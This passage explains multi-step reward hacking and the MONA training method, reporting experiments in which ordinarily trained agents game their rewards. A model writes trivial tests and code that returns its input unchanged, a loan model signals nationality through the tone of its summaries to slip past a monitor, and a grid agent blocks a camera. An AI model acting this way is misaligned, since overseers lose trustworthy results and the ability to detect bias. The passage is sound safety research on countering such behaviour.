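Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, where the high return requires at least two steps and no single step is enough. A score for the outcome can't detect the trick, because the first step has changed the evidence the score depends on, and the camera records the same empty table as on a good evening. Someone who checks each step separately may also see nothing wrong with moving a bin.

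Learning a value function makes it easier for the robot to learn to hide the bin. After this has worked a few times, temporal-difference learning raises the value of moving the bin, just as it raises the value of finding a sponge. The better the critic assigns credit to early steps, the sooner the robot learns the trick.

### Asking an overseer instead of waiting for the outcome

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It removes the learned value of the future from training and puts an overseer's judgement in its place. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the step with the highest Q value, while MONA favours the step that maximises

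$$r(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's prediction of how much the step will help later, made without seeing its outcome. The robot can still learn to fetch a sponge before wiping, because the overseer understands why that helps. It has no incentive to move the bin, because moving it earns no immediate reward and makes no sense to an overseer who wants the table cleared.

Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, and gave both methods the same rewards in each.

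In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that almost any program would pass. For a sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned a lower training reward but solved more of the problems, as measured by separate tests.

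The second setting was a simulated loan office. The model summarised an application, then decided whether to accept it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. By design, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

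With ordinary training, the model exceeded 0.4 without setting off the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and its decisions matched the tone of the descriptions. With MONA, the model reached about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality had little effect on its decisions.

The third environment was a grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box in the hole, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box for more reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original study's released data that the agent blocked the camera 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. The agent trained with MONA never blocked it and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

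These settings are small, and the researchers built a multi-step trick into each one. They are better evidence for the argument about incentives than for how MONA would perform on a long software project.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't optimise the total. In the loan office, the lost reward came from discrimination, so losing it was an improvement, but in other tasks it could come from a good strategy that the overseer didn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an AlphaGo move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it.

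How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. If the approval equals the true future value under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the future value under an expert's policy, MONA finds a policy at least as good as the expert's. In the grid world, an agent with no approval signal could complete the task only by optimising over more steps, and when it optimised over many steps, it blocked the camera again.

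The approval also must not depend on outcomes, which rules out the kind of critic that ReAd and most other planners use. In the loan office, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from the summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again.

A practical system would probably need a learned overseer, since people can't rate every step. Heath tried several in the grid world. With the best one, the agent showed no observed reward hacking but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These were pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so the agent may have needed more training.

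MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. If the dinner robot were rewarded as soon as the table was empty, instead of at the end of the evening, it would get the full reward immediately for putting the last plate in the bin. The overseer's disapproval would have to outweigh that reward to deter the robot. The agent can also gain by making a bad step look useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised better monitoring first.

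### What other safeguards would miss

A separate safety constraint blocks a step no matter how high its score, much as a feasibility critic can block an impossible step. A ban on putting food in the bin would stop the robot from throwing away the guest's dinner, but it could still empty the table by putting the plate on the floor. In an open setting, there are usually too many ways to reach a result for anyone to list all the bad ones.

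Bans on specific actions can still work. In a small preliminary test by Prasad and colleagues, agents cheated in none of four runs with rules against specific cheats, and in four of five runs after the researchers removed those rules. The general rule had only a weak effect in their main study, which suggests that the system should enforce constraints where possible, rather than rely on the prompt alone.

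Held-out evaluation exposed the false compiler immediately, but it works only if it measures something the original score omits. Testing the dinner robot in 100 new homes would reveal nothing if the test still checked only whether the table was empty, so someone would have to ask the guests. A held-out test also becomes less useful if developers keep using it to choose between systems, and it comes too late for actions that nobody can undo.

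Showing the agent more of the tests is not a reliable substitute. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the database's gap fell from 35 to 9 points, but the C compiler's grew by 25 points.

A limit on revision rounds would have helped in the essay study, where the human scores for GPT-3.5 eventually fell. But the right limit is hard to choose, because the evaluator's scores did not reflect the decline. A limit also can't stop a bad step in the planner's first proposal, and more capable models may need fewer rounds to find an exploit.

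People can review a plan in words more easily than a list of motor commands. Anyone who reads "put the full plate in the bin" can object before the robot moves. Review is much less effective when the plan is thousands of lines of code, or when a problem shows only in a pattern across many cases. Each loan summary looked reasonable alone, so a reader would have had to compare applicants to notice the bias.

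Review and MONA could therefore complement each other. People are best at judging a single step whose purpose they understand, and MONA removes the incentive to prepare a trick several steps ahead. Combining them still requires steps small enough for a person to judge, and enough people, or a good enough learned overseer, to judge them.
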